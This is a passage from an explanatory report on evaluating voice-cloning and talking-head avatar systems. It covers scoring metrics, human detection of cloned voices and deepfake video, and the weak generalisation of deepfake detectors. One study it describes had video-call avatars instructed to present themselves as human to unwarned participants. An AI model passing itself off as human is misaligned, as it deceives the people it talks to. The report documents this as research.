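To find the word error rate, a speech recogniser transcribes the generated speech and a program compares the transcript with the script:

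word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) ÷ words in the script

Suppose the lecturer's script contains "the results were not significant". The word error rate for the sentence is 20 per cent whether the clone leaves out "not" or says "result" instead of "results". Melody and pace don't affect the rate unless they cause the speech recogniser to get a word wrong.

The recogniser's mistakes and differences in spelling also count as errors, and they made up most of the raw error rates in a ten-language test in *HeyGen Voice*. The paper therefore counted an error only when the recogniser and a second AI model, which also listened to the clip, agreed that the speech departed from the script. By that count, five current systems got between 0.013 and 0.079 per cent of characters wrong, rates too low to separate them.

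Speaker-similarity scores depend partly on the recording. In another HeyGen test, clones scored 0.739 against the reference recording but only 0.590 against a real recording of the same person made elsewhere, even after software had isolated the voices. The gap probably reflects differences in the room, the microphone and the manner of speaking, so a system can raise its score by copying the echo in the reference recording along with the voice.

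### Scores for video

Sync-C and Sync-D come from SyncNet, a network that turns short stretches of sound and mouth movement into lists of numbers. *THEval. Evaluation Framework for Talking Head Video Generation* (Quignon, Chopin and colleagues, 2025) describes the calculation. The program shifts the sound by up to ten frames in either direction and measures the distance between the lists at each of the 21 positions. Sync-D is the smallest distance, and Sync-C is the median distance minus the smallest.

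If the median distance is 15 and the smallest is 7, Sync-D is 7 and Sync-C is 8. If wider mouth movements raise the median to 16 but leave the smallest distance at 7, Sync-C rises to 9, although the lips fit the sound no better. The program also uses whichever time offset gives the smallest distance, so audio that runs a constant fifth of a second late should barely change either score.

Several developers suspect that exaggerated mouth movements inflate automatic scores. *UniTalking* (2026) gives this as the likely reason for a rival system's unusually high Sync-C. In *Live Avatar* (2025), OmniAvatar had strong automatic scores, but 20 viewers rated it lower for naturalness because its movements were exaggerated.

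File formats also affect the scores. When Quignon and colleagues changed only the audio encoding, the scores moved by 0.4 on average and by as much as 1.2 for some videos, though a person would not notice the difference. In the main test by Ditto's developers, Ditto led Hallo2 by 0.33, which means little unless the files were prepared in the same way.

Face similarity is the cosine between a face-recognition network's embeddings of a generated frame and of the photograph. A motionless face scores well, as Ditto's failed version showed, and averaging can hide brief faults. *Avatar V* sampled two frames a second and dropped the highest and lowest tenth of the scores. For a ten-second clip, that leaves 16 of the 250 frames, so a face that distorts for a quarter of a second may not affect the final score.

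The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares a collection of generated images with a collection of real ones. An image-recognition network describes every image with a list of numbers, and the program compares the average and the spread of those numbers. For a single number, the distance is:

(real average − generated average)² + (real spread − generated spread)²

Suppose the real and generated images both have an average of 5, but the real ones have a spread of 2 and the generated ones have a spread of 1. The distance is 0 + 1 = 1, because the generated images vary too little. The full formula also compares how the numbers vary together.

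Shuffling the frames of a video would leave its FID unchanged. The Fréchet video distance (FVD), the "video distance" in the earlier tables, uses a network that takes in short clips, so movement affects the score. According to Quignon and colleagues, FVD still depends more on the quality of single frames than on how they follow one another. Both distances are unreliable for small collections, and many tests use only a few hundred videos.

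Some other scores compare each generated frame with the real frame at the same moment, which penalises harmless differences in timing. Suppose a real speaker's eyes close in the second of four frames (0, 1, 0, 0) and the generated eyes close in the third (0, 0, 1, 0). The squared errors add up to 2, while a face that never blinks has an error of only 1. *Temporally-Aligned Evaluation for Audio-Driven Talking Head Generation* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lets each frame match a nearby one, as long as the order stays the same. The late blink then adds almost no error, but the missing blink still adds about 1.

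### VASA-1 against real footage

In their 2024 test on one-minute clips, Xu and colleagues ran the same scores on the real videos:

| | Real video | VASA-1, 50 steps | VASA-1, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lip sync (Sync-C) | 7.192 | 7.957 | 8.293 |
| Head movement | 0.405 | 0.316 | 0.243 |
| Fit between head movement and speech | 0.559 | 0.465 | 0.523 |
| Video distance (FVD) | 29.2 | 105.9 | 117.1 |

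Guidance made VASA-1 score better than the real speakers on lip sync, but the heads it generated moved 22 per cent less between frames, and its video distance was more than three times that of the real videos. Real videos don't have a distance of zero, presumably because two samples of real clips also differ. On shorter clips, mostly interviews and news reports, the gap in head movement was wider, at 0.304 for VASA-1 and 0.505 for the real speakers.

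A developer who tuned VASA-1 by lip sync alone would pick the ten-step version, even though it is less like real video on measures of head movement and video distance.

The fit between head movement and speech also improved with fewer steps. The score for this fit depends heavily on timing and only slightly on how much the head moves. When Xu and colleagues halved the head movement in real clips, the score fell from 0.608 to 0.584, but when they shifted the movement by two frames, it fell to 0.206. A video can therefore beat real footage on one score without looking real. Xu and colleagues wrote that VASA-1's videos still contained identifiable artefacts.

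Two years later, HeyGen's Avatar V showed a similar pattern. On 36 test cases, its Sync-C was 8.97, against 7.93 for the real recordings, while Sync-D, the distance at the best match between lips and sound, was almost identical at 6.75 and 6.76. The higher Sync-C therefore came from a larger distance when lips and sound were misaligned, which is what wider mouth movements would produce.

Avatar V scored 0.840 on face similarity, close to the 0.861 for real footage. Google's Veo 3.1 had the best picture quality in the test, at 4.95 against Avatar V's 4.85, but its face similarity was only 0.714, so its faces looked less like the right person. None of the four scores measures how much the head moves, so this comparison can't show whether Avatar V has closed the gap in head movement that VASA-1 left.

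### What viewers prefer

Quignon and colleagues showed people two videos side by side and asked which looked more realistic, collecting 3,519 answers about 17 systems. They then checked whether the automatic scores ranked the systems in the same order, with a correlation of 1 meaning perfect agreement. The correlations for Sync-C, Sync-D, FID and FVD lay between −0.27 and 0.29, and none was clearly different from zero. With only 17 systems, these estimates are rough, and the true figure for FVD could be anywhere from −0.32 to 0.78.

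Wav2Lip helps explain the poor result for the lip-sync score. It was trained using SyncNet, which produces that score, so it learned to raise it. Wav2Lip scored highest on lip sync, but viewers rarely chose it.

The researchers propose eight measures of their own, each of which compares a system with real footage:

score = 1 − |generated − real| ÷ real

Too much movement now lowers the score as much as too little. Applied to VASA-1's figures, the formula gives 0.89 for lip sync and 0.78 for head movement, because those figures exceed the real speakers'. The average of the eight measures correlated with viewers' choices at 0.87. However, the measures were chosen partly because they agreed with human preferences, so the correlation may be lower for new systems and new viewers.

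Ditto's blind study with ten viewers shows the same disagreement on a small scale. Li and colleagues used five pairs of portrait and sound track, which gave 150 comparisons for each system. The first two columns of scores come from a separate set of nine videos:

| System | Video distance | Sync-C | Wins for picture | Wins for lip sync | Wins for natural movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ditto | 219 | 8.07 | 84.0% | 80.7% | 48.7% |
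| Hallo2 | 245 | 7.74 | 40.7% | 45.3% | 59.3% |
| Hallo | 272 | 7.65 | 21.3% | 36.0% | 33.3% |
| EchoMimic | 396 | 5.73 | 54.0% | 38.0% | 58.7% |

EchoMimic had by far the worst automatic scores, but viewers found its expressions and head movements about as natural as Hallo2's and more natural than Ditto's.

The benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, which covers 20 systems including Ditto, is consistent with Li and colleagues' view that the problem comes from the motion space. Systems with a motion space were the fastest and had the smoothest movement between frames. Over whole clips, though, their movement was less lifelike than that of systems that generate the full video directly. Systems that concentrate on the lips had the best lip sync, and no design was best on every measure.

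### Faults that remain

Mouths are still difficult to generate in late 2026. The Meituan LongCat Team's *LongCat-Video-Avatar 1.6 Technical Report* (2026) describes lips that look tense or strained even when they broadly follow the sound. In its tests, an audio guidance strength of 4 also turned the lips too red and the teeth slightly green, and lowering the strength to 3 visibly reduced both faults. In *Kandinsky S2V 1.0* (2026), raters judged teeth and mouths separately from the rest of the picture, and preferred those of the commercial HeyGen Avatar IV to those of the developers' own system. In older systems such as Hallo, teeth could change shape between frames.

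Long videos have improved. LongCat extends a video clip by clip, which makes it prone to drift. To counter this, the new version was trained to continue its own flawed output, with corrections from a teacher model that had access to frames of real video. It can now run for more than ten minutes without losing quality. *Avatar-Forever* (2026) presents a continuous video of over 11 minutes, but reports that rival systems tend to repeat gestures, which viewers have far more time to notice in an hour-long lecture. It also reports that these systems tend to change posture stiffly and barely move the upper body.

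The LongCat team collected 33,051 votes on six systems, and its own came second, behind OmniHuman-2.0. The team thinks OmniHuman-2.0 may have gained votes by adding detail that the original photograph lacked. If so, viewers partly preferred a more attractive picture to a more faithful one, which a lecturer might not want.

Systems that work from sound alone often produce flat delivery. On Quignon and colleagues' scale, where a score of 1 matches real footage, eight such systems scored between 0.08 and 0.60 for head movement. Other systems exaggerate movement, as OmniAvatar and FLOAT did with the mouth. The systems tested date from 2020 to 2025, so the best current ones may do better.

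There is little evidence on profile views because the five most widely used test collections consist mainly of well-lit faces seen from the front. Quignon and colleagues also used mostly frontal faces and deferred side views to later work. Zhang and colleagues added 60 harder videos with fast head movements and partly covered faces, and found only a modest decline, though they relied on automatic scores. None of the scores above separately measures hair movement, which is another gap in the tests.

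In speech synthesis, technical vocabulary is much harder than everyday sentences. In Abebe and Moslem's test of scientific speech, the best system got 9.0 per cent of Chinese characters wrong. In Arabic, the word error rate was high but the character error rate was 7.2 per cent, since one wrong letter makes the whole word count as an error.

Extra training helped OmniVoice only a little. Abebe and Moslem had three models read sentences from research talks, kept the best version of each sentence, and fine-tuned OmniVoice on the results. Its Arabic word error rate fell from 24.4 to 22.8 per cent, while errors in French and Chinese rose slightly. They used no human listeners, so the speech recogniser may have caused some of these errors.

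Accents remain a problem when a cloned voice speaks a different language from the original recording. Listeners in HeyGen's test preferred its clones to those of a rival, Cartesia Sonic 3.6, in 70 per cent of decided votes when the recording and script were in the same language, and in 87 per cent when the languages differed. Cartesia's rating for native-sounding speech was also much lower when the languages differed, although the two groups contained different mixtures of languages. HeyGen's error test covered ten widely spoken languages, so its near-perfect results are weak evidence of how well it handles less common ones.

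### Matching the voice to the pictured place

Most systems copy the echo in the reference recording. A clone that sounds right on its own can therefore sound wrong in a video, for example when the reference was recorded in a corridor but the video shows the speaker in a quiet studio.

HeyGen Voice, released in October 2026, avoids this by describing the speaker and the scene separately. A language model uses the picture and the user's chosen style to write one description of how the person should speak and another of how the place should sound. The speech generator receives both along with its other inputs.

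Ordinary training would not teach it to use the picture. The reference and the target usually come from the same recording, so the model can simply copy the room from the reference. HeyGen's researchers trained the model in five stages:

1. The model learns to read scripts in many languages in a given voice.
2. The researchers alter the apparent microphone, room and phrasing of each reference but leave the target unchanged, so the model has to get the setting from the picture and descriptions.
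3. The model trains on real recordings of the same person in different places, which also teach it how people change their delivery.
4. Reinforcement learning rewards clear words and a close likeness.
5. A small adapter learns more expressive delivery, first from the preferences of an AI judge and then from those of human listeners. Users can adjust its strength.

The second stage resembles Seed-VC's training on altered voices.

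Users choose between two cloning policies. "Voice-clone" keeps the speaker's timbre, accent and cadence but fits the delivery and acoustics to the picture. "Full-clone" continues the reference recording, including its room acoustics. For long scripts, the program reuses one sample of speech as an anchor, so the voice and room acoustics don't change between passages.

HeyGen ran nearly all the tests itself. In the largest, paid listeners compared clones made from everyday recordings, and the picture given to HeyGen Voice always showed a podcast studio. The figures are HeyGen's share of the votes that weren't ties:

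| Comparison | Narrator for a whole lesson | Clarity | Naturalness | Likeness to the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voice-clone against ElevenLabs v4 | 61.5% | 78.4% | 50.2% | 43.1% |
| Full-clone against ElevenLabs v4 | 47.3% | 65.5% | 43.9% | 63.0% |
| Voice-clone against Cartesia Sonic 3.6 | 77.9% | 86.6% | 69.6% | 22.7% |
| Full-clone against Cartesia Sonic 3.6 | 60.8% | 75.0% | 46.0% | 53.8% |

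Listeners would choose voice-clone over full-clone for a lesson, although it sounds less like the recording. Some of the difference is only that voice-clone leaves out the recording's echo, but some volunteers who heard clones of themselves also said it sounded less like their own voice. Even so, when 43 volunteers rated videos of themselves out of 100, they gave voice-clone 76.1 and full-clone 72.6, a difference that could be due to chance. Cartesia scored 63.1 and ElevenLabs 59.2. In a separate blind test on HeyGen's platform, users cloning their own voices picked full-clone over ElevenLabs in 62 per cent of 8,332 votes and over Cartesia in 54 per cent of 7,286.

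The only outside test is a public leaderboard run by the company Artificial Analysis. In October 2026, voice-clone ranked first with 1,201 points, compared with 1,182 for a Qwen model. Listeners never hear the original speaker, so the ranking doesn't measure how closely a cloned voice resembles the original.

Support is weaker for the central idea, that the voice should suit the place. Five reviewers compared videos set in 50 locations, including a cathedral and a cave, and voted on which voice sounded as if it had been recorded there. HeyGen Voice won 65 per cent of decided votes against Cartesia, 55 per cent against ElevenLabs and 52.5 per cent against Seedance 2.5. The last two results are not clearly different from an even split. HeyGen Voice clearly beat all three on background sound, but ElevenLabs and Cartesia don't generate any.

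## What listeners and viewers can tell

Headlines about cloned voices often merge three questions that can have different answers: whether a voice sounds human, whether it sounds like a particular person, and whether listeners can tell real recordings from generated ones. A clone of the lecturer's voice might sound completely human but like somebody else. Students might also accept a clone in an ordinary lesson but notice it when asked to listen for a fake.

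### Does it sound like the same person?

*People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) tested separately whether clones sound like the original speakers and whether listeners can detect them. The researchers recorded 220 American speakers and cloned each voice from two recordings with ElevenLabs' instant cloning service. In the likeness test, 304 people heard pairs of clips with different words and judged whether the same person was speaking. Nobody told them that some of the voices were generated. For pairs from different people, the researchers picked voices that a speaker-verification network rated as similar.

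In *VIPBench*, Tang and Groh (2026) asked 1,290 listeners the same question about 100 American public figures, using clones from the company Cartesia. The table shows how often listeners answered "same person". The rates for the volunteers are those of the median listener, while the rates for the public figures are averages over all answers.

| Pair of clips | Volunteers | Public figures |
|---|---|---|
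| Two real recordings of one person | 100% | 69% |
| A real recording and a clone of that person | 83% | 59% |
| Real recordings of two people | 11% | 26% |
| A real recording and a clone of someone else | 4% | 27% |

Clones did worse than real recordings in both experiments, but most listeners accepted them. The public figures' scores were lower even for real speech, probably because their clips came from different interviews and podcasts. People often hear two recordings of an unfamiliar speaker as two people. The volunteers answered prompts through the same web page, so each person's clips probably shared a room and a microphone, and a clone can copy the sound of both.

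Tang and Groh also compared the listeners' answers with the speaker-similarity scores of eleven networks. The best network accounted for 61 per cent of the variation in those answers that any score could have predicted. At high scores, listeners said "same person" less often for generated speech than the results for real recordings would predict. A developer who reports a high similarity score may therefore overstate how much a clone sounds like the person.

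### Does it sound human?

Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, used recordings of 40 people, clones of those 40 voices and 40 generic synthetic voices that imitated nobody in particular. ElevenLabs software made both synthetic sets, and each clone drew on about four minutes of speech. The researchers ran three experiments with 50 listeners each. The table shows how often listeners labelled each type of voice "human":

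| Voices in the experiment | Human voices | Clones | Generic voices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human and generic | 81% | – | 41% |
| Human and cloned | 62% | 58% | – |
| All three | 72% | 70% | 39% |

In earlier research, people judged some AI-generated faces to be human more often than photographs of real faces, an effect called hyperrealism. Neither voice experiment found this effect. Listeners judged clones to be human slightly less often than human recordings, by four and two percentage points, and these differences could be due to chance. These listeners tended to answer "human" whatever they heard, so the clones' score of 58 per cent is not evidence of hyperrealism. A few individual clones did get higher realness ratings than the people they copied, though each voice spoke only one short sentence.

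All three experiments used the same human recordings, but these scored from 62 to 81 per cent, because listeners began to doubt them when the other voices were good clones rather than generic ones. The clones' 58 per cent should therefore not be compared with the 81 per cent for human voices, which comes from a different experiment.

Queen Mary University of London announced these results under the headline *AI voices are now indistinguishable from real human voices*, which is too broad. Listeners could tell the generic voices from human ones fairly well. For the clones, the headline fits the conditions tested, in which listeners didn't know the speakers and Lavan and colleagues had removed breaths, background noise and hesitations from the clips.

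A cloned voice can also be easier to understand than a human one without sounding more human. Patti Adank and Han Wang added steady noise to sentences from ten English speakers and their ElevenLabs clones, and asked 80 listeners to type what they heard. The listeners got 67.5 per cent of the clones' words right and 54.1 per cent of the humans', according to Dolan's *AI voice clones are easier to understand in noisy environments* (2026). AIP Publishing's *AI Voices Are Easier to Understand than Human Voices* (2026) reports that the advantage also held for older listeners, Americans and speech filtered to imitate a cochlear implant. The clones had less of the tiny wobble in pitch and loudness that natural voices have, but Adank and Wang haven't established why the clones were easier to understand. When listeners heard a human and a clone say the same sentence, they still picked out the human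 70.4 per cent of the time.

### Can listeners sort real from fake?

For their detection test, Barrington and colleagues played single clips to another 300 people, who labelled each one real or generated. Half the clips were clones, though the listeners didn't know the proportion. They correctly labelled 60.8 per cent of the clones and 67.4 per cent of the real voices, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. About a fifth of the listeners did no better than guessing on the clones.

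Accuracy on clones alone can mislead, because a person who calls everything fake gets every clone right. Psychologists therefore separate sensitivity, which is how well someone can tell the two apart, from response bias, which is how readily they give one answer. They calculate sensitivity as:

sensitivity = z(share of clones called fake) − z(share of real voices called fake)

The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so that 50 per cent becomes 0 and 84 per cent becomes about 1. Barrington and colleagues' listeners called 60.8 per cent of clones and 32.6 per cent of real voices fake, so their sensitivity, the difference between the two z values, was 0.27 − (−0.45) = 0.72. A person with that sensitivity should pick the human voice from a pair of one real and one cloned voice about 70 per cent of the time, which is what Adank and Wang found. Lavan and colleagues' listeners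 had a sensitivity of only 0.10 for clones, perhaps because the cleaning had removed useful clues.

Suppose someone with a sensitivity of 0.72 hears 1,000 voice messages, ten of which are clones. A warning about voice fraud has made this person more suspicious but no better at telling clones from real voices, and they now call 80 per cent of the clones fake. By the same formula, z for the real voices is 0.84 − 0.72 = 0.12, so they also call 55 per cent of the real voices fake.

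| | Clones caught, out of 10 | Real messages called fake, out of 990 | "Fake" answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the warning | 6 | about 320 | 1.8% |
| After the warning | 8 | about 540 | 1.5% |

In the experiment, where half the clips were clones, about 65 per cent of the "fake" answers were right. Among the messages, where real ones outnumber clones by 99 to 1, fewer than 2 per cent of those answers are right. The warning catches two more clones but adds about 220 false alarms. That may be worthwhile if a false alarm only means ringing the person back.

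### Growing suspicion of real speech

Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, found signs that people have already become more suspicious of recorded speech. They ran an online game in which 1,768 people judged clips from 138 speech generators and voice converters, along with real recordings, and compared the results with a similar game from 2021. Accuracy on fakes barely changed, going from 72.9 to 71.2 per cent, but accuracy on real speech fell from 72.7 to 64.1 per cent.

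Müller and Choong conclude that people hear the faults in fakes just as well as before but trust real speech less. But added suspicion alone should have raised accuracy on fakes to about 80 per cent, which doesn't fit the figures. By the formula above, sensitivity fell from 1.21 to 0.92, so the fakes have probably also become harder to detect. The two games used different real recordings, which could account for part of the fall.

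Players recognised 76.8 per cent of fakes from flow-matching systems, but only 65.9 per cent from language models that predict speech tokens and 61.3 per cent from commercial services. Fakes heard outside an experiment probably come from the two types of generator that are harder to recognise, since these are the easiest to get.

Bias can go in either direction. Lavan and colleagues' listeners leaned towards answering "human" when they compared clones with people, while visitors to a website about spotting fakes expect to find them. Neither setting shows how suspicious people are when they answer the phone.

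### Practice and clues

Training has done little to help people detect fake speech. In *Warning*, Mai, Bray and colleagues (2023) tested 529 people in English and Mandarin. They spotted 73 per cent of fakes, and hearing examples beforehand helped only slightly. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* (2026), brief training changed how listeners' brains responded to generated speech but did not improve their answers.

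Müller and Choong's players learned the right answer after every clip. Their scores rose from 67 per cent in the first five rounds to 71 per cent after more than 15, and stopped improving after about 20. Some of that gain may come from weaker players dropping out.

Longer and less scripted speech may help listeners more. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2024) describe a follow-up in their preprint in which 30 people heard 25 new clips. The median accuracy was 56.7 per cent for scripted speech, 76.7 for unscripted speech and 83.3 for clips that contained both, but with so few listeners the differences could be due to chance. The researchers suggest asking a suspicious caller open-ended questions.

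Listeners in the main experiments mostly said they relied on inflection, accent, breathing and background noise. Background noise had no significant effect on their accuracy, and it would be an especially poor clue on the phone because real calls are noisy too. The six clips that every listener classified correctly were all real recordings and contained mouth clicks and hesitations such as "um".

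### Familiar voices and phone calls

Most of these experiments used strangers' voices, but a fraudster would more likely copy the voice of the victim's relative or manager. People who know a voice well should be harder to fool. In *Hello, It's Me* (2021), about half of the participants accepted a synthetic copy of an unfamiliar voice or weren't sure, compared with 20 per cent for famous voices. These percentages are out of date because the technology has improved so much, but knowing the speaker may still help.

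Newer studies indirectly support the advantage of knowing a speaker's voice. In *Perception and Social Evaluation of Cloned and Recorded Voices* (2025), 47 people rated recordings and clones of their own voice and a friend's, and 47 strangers rated the same voices. The strangers tended to find the clones more trustworthy, attractive and competent than the recordings. People who knew the voices rated the clones the same or lower, and preferred clones that sounded more like the real person. The researchers suggest that cloning software smooths out accents and speaking styles, which pleases strangers but removes what friends listen for. Participants gave their impressions of the voices but were not asked to judge whether they were real or fake.

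In *Known-Voice Cloning and the Limits of Personality Transfer for Character Design*, Kuch, van Lier and colleagues (2026) gave an animated character the cloned voice of an online content creator whom the 65 participants followed. Many recognised the voice but said it differed from the original. The researchers used XTTSv2, an older open model, so listeners might say this less often about current clones.

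Cloned voices could be harder to detect over the phone. A traditional phone line cuts off sound above about 3.4 kHz, while Lavan and colleagues' clips kept frequencies up to 11 kHz and Barrington and colleagues' up to 22 kHz. Neither team tested phone-quality sound, so the size of the effect is unknown. Their listeners also knew they had to judge the voices, whereas a person taking a call is thinking about what the caller wants.

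### Generated faces

Video gives people more to judge, which sometimes helps. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) describes experiments on political speeches in which people were worse at telling real speeches from fake ones with a transcript than with sound or video. Fakes that used synthetic speech fooled them more often than fakes that used a voice actor.

In *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026), people recognised 79 per cent of real videos and 72 per cent of fakes. Their confidence was nearly the same for both, at 3.57 and 3.56, so it did not indicate whether they had caught a fake. The 24 viewers in *You Can't Spot a Deepfake* (2026) correctly identified 88 per cent of real videos and 73 per cent of fakes. In one selected group of clips, however, they recognised only 46 per cent of the fakes, no better than guessing. Overall rates for video therefore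 depend heavily on which fakes the researchers choose.

Live avatars were much easier to recognise. In *The DeepSpeak-Agentic Dataset*, Barrington, Bohacek and Farid (2026) put 200 people into video calls with avatars from HeyGen and its competitor Tavus. The avatars had instructions to present themselves as human, and nobody warned the participants. Afterwards, 80.5 per cent said they had realised within ten seconds that they were talking to an avatar, and only two people said they never had. Participants most often mentioned unnatural movement, followed by tone of voice, facial expressions and a too-perfect appearance.

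These answers probably make detection look easier than it was. The researchers asked participants how long they had taken to realise they were talking to an AI, which gave the answer away, and some may have remembered early doubts as certainty. No participant talked to a real person, so the experiment can't show how often people would mistake a human caller for an avatar. The avatars also took 3.8 seconds on average to reply, while people talking face to face typically take about a quarter of a second. Few participants named the delay as a clue, but it may have made them suspicious, and faster systems would reduce it. The avatars used stock faces and voices, so the calls didn't test whether an avatar could pass for someone the participants knew.

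## How software detects or marks synthetic recordings

A detector estimates from the sound or picture alone whether software generated a recording. It works without the cooperation of whoever made the recording, but it gives only a probability. A watermark is a signal that a marking program hides in generated speech or video. If the matching software finds the signal, that is strong evidence that the program processed the recording. A provenance record is signed data attached to a file. It can show who signed the file and whether the contents have changed since.

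### What detectors learn

A detector is a classifier, a network trained on recordings labelled real or fake to estimate the probability that a new recording is fake. Training typically uses the same kind of loss as speaker verification. The network learns which features to use. In speech, these may include fine waveform details that a vocoder had to fill in, or an unnaturally steady pitch.

Audio detectors differ mainly in their input. The simplest treat a spectrogram as an image, while AASIST, a widely used design, works directly on the waveform. Most of the best current detectors adapt a pretrained speech network like those in Ditto and VASA-1.

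Some face detectors score individual frames for unnatural textures or for edges where software has pasted one face over another, then average the scores. Others compare successive frames, which can reveal flicker. Audio-visual detectors test whether the mouth movements fit the sound. They could catch a real video of the lecturer with a cloned sound track, even if the voice and the picture each seem genuine.

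A network may instead learn a shortcut unrelated to generation. In *Circumventing Shortcuts in Audio-visual Deepfake Detection Datasets with Unsupervised Learning*, Smeu, Boldisor and colleagues (2025) found that the fake clips in two popular collections began with a very short silence, which alone was enough to separate nearly all the fakes from the real clips. A common score for detectors is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen fake gets a higher fake score than a randomly chosen real recording. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector gets 1. *Generalizing Video DeepFake Detection by Self-generated Audio-Visual Pseudo-Fakes* (2026) lists an audio-visual detector with an AUC of 0.978 on one collection but only 0.501 on trimmed clips.

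### Equal error rate and thresholds

In ASVspoof 5, an international competition in detecting fake speech, detectors give higher scores to speech that seems real. The user sets a threshold, and the detector accepts recordings that score above it and rejects the rest. For example, a threshold of 0.2 might reject 1 per cent of real recordings and accept 12 per cent of fakes, while a threshold of 0.7 might reject 15 per cent of real recordings and accept 1 per cent of fakes. If both error rates were 4 per cent at a threshold of 0.4, the detector's equal error rate (EER) would be 4 per cent.

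Finding the threshold that makes the two errors equal requires knowing which recordings are fake. In practice, users have to choose a threshold in advance, and a low EER doesn't guarantee that the chosen threshold will work. According to the organisers' first account, *ASVspoof 5* (2024), the best system had an EER of 2.59 per cent but accepted every recording, including the fakes, at the threshold they had chosen.

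The organisers assumed that 5 per cent of recordings are fake and that accepting a fake is ten times as serious as rejecting a real recording. This gives a threshold of −ln(0.95 × 1 ÷ (0.05 × 10)), or −0.64. It suits scores that are the logarithm of the ratio between how likely the recording would be if it were real and how likely it would be if it were fake. The best system's scores all lay between 0 and 1, so this threshold would accept every recording as real.

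Wang, Delgado and colleagues (2026), in a later paper also called *ASVspoof 5*, show that converting each score y to ln(y ÷ (1 − y)) largely fixes this. A score of 0.2 becomes −1.39, and the program rejects the recording.

### Results on familiar and unfamiliar fakes

ASVspoof 5 drew on recordings of almost 2,000 English speakers, and 53 teams took part. The test fakes came from methods absent from the training data. The organisers' reference detectors, which had worked well in earlier competitions, had equal error rates of 29 and 36 per cent. The best team that used only the competition's training data reached 8.61 per cent. A system built on a pretrained network reached 2.59 per cent.

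Reported error rates for commercial detectors on this data are now much lower. *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (2026) cites EERs of 0.38 to 0.79 per cent for four of them, taken from the leaderboard *Speech DF Arena* (2025). The leaderboard doesn't document which ASVspoof 5 recordings it used. Its maintainers plan to withhold the labels of future test sets to reduce the risk of data leakage.

After the competition, four of the five leading teams ran their systems on 6,000 recordings from each of several other collections. The last one contains real and fake speech of 58 celebrities and politicians, gathered from social networks and video sites:

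| Test recordings | EER of the four systems |
|---|---|
| ASVspoof 5 | 3.3 to 4.3% |
| ASVspoof 2015 | 10.4 to 12.3% |
| ASVspoof 2019 | 16.3 to 26.6% |
| ASVspoof 2021, transmitted speech | 13.1 to 25.6% |
| ASVspoof 2021, compressed speech | 10.6 to 14.9% |
| In-the-Wild | 6.9 to 14.7% |

The error rates were higher because the systems had learned features of one collection that didn't carry over to the others. Better fakes can't explain the increase, since the generators of 2015 were far cruder than those in ASVspoof 5.

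Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, tested detectors on material that people had actually encountered. They collected 45 hours of video and 56.5 hours of audio that users of social media and the detection site TrueMedia.org had flagged as possibly fake in 2024. They then tested published detectors before and after fine-tuning them on 60 per cent of the new material:

| Detector | AUC on its original test data | AUC on the new material | AUC after fine-tuning |
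|---|---|---|---|
| AASIST (audio) | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.91 |
| RawNet2 (audio) | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.88 |
| P3 (audio) | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| GenConViT (video) | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| FTCN (video) | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Styleflow (video) | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.56 |

In tests in December 2024, the best commercial detectors correctly classified 89 per cent of the audio and 78 per cent of the video. The audio figure is probably too high because, when the researchers couldn't trace a clip to its source, they labelled it fake only if it had audible signs of generation and at least two commercial detectors agreed. The best fine-tuned audio detector reached 86 per cent, so the companies' advantage may come mainly from better training data.

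Newer benchmarks show the same weakness. In *AT-ADD*, Xie, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on speech from 20 generators and tested them on 27 other sources of fake speech, including F5-TTS, CosyVoice 3 and OpenVoice V2. They scored the detectors by macro-F1, which averages how well a detector handles real and fake speech. A perfect detector scores 100, and a program that called every test recording fake would score about 46.

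The detector based on a pretrained network scored 99.7 on new recordings from familiar generators but 76.7 on the main test. AASIST fell from 94.2 to 60.4. A spectrogram detector fell from 81.9 to 47.4, hardly better than the score for calling every recording fake. The winner of the accompanying competition combined three pretrained models and scored 90.7.

The five leading entries detected nearly all the fakes from most generators, but on average only 73 per cent of those from BigVGAN, a vocoder that can rebuild a real recording from its spectrogram. The words, voice and delivery in a rebuilt recording come from a real person and only the waveform is artificial, which may be why these clips were hard to detect.

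Some entries caught more fakes by labelling too many recordings as fake, as some human listeners do. On one collection of real speech, the fifth-placed entry labelled 83 per cent of the recordings as fake, and the second-placed entry 20 per cent.

Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026), in *DF26*, tested nine video detectors on silent five-second clips of people speaking in public. Seven general-purpose video generators, including Veo 3.1 and Kling 3.0, had made the fakes from text prompts or pictures. The detectors had all been trained on FaceForensics++, a 2019 collection of manipulated faces. Their AUCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.94 on a collection of face swaps and talking faces, but from 0.44 to 0.70 on the new clips. Human viewers recognised 53 per cent of the new fakes.

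On clips from the four commercial generators, one detector had an AUC of 0.345, meaning that it rated the generated video as more real than the genuine one in about two out of three pairs. These results are a reason for caution about detectors trained on old data. They don't show how well a detector trained on recent video would perform, or how well any of the nine detectors would perform on a face animated from audio.

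### New generators, compression and phone lines

Each generator leaves its own traces, so a detector trained to recognize one vocoder's traces may miss speech from another. Fakes made with older methods can also be hard to detect. In ASVspoof 5, the hardest fakes for systems without pretrained networks came from MaryTTS, an old program that joins snippets of real recordings. Its output probably lacks the traces that neural generators leave. For systems with pretrained networks, MaryTTS fakes were among the easiest to detect.

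More varied training data help, but not on every kind of recording. Wang and colleagues trained one detector on seven combinations of the 2015, 2019 and ASVspoof 5 data. The best combination overall gave an EER of 2.0 per cent on the In-the-Wild recordings, but 25.9 per cent on Codecfake, a collection of speech made with neural codecs. Most research uses neutral speech read from a text, and most detectors need the complete file, so *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models* (2026) identifies emotional speech and live audio as gaps in the tests.

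Compression discards details that people barely hear, and some of the traces may be among them. A phone line also removes the high frequencies. ASVspoof 5 measured these effects with a cost:

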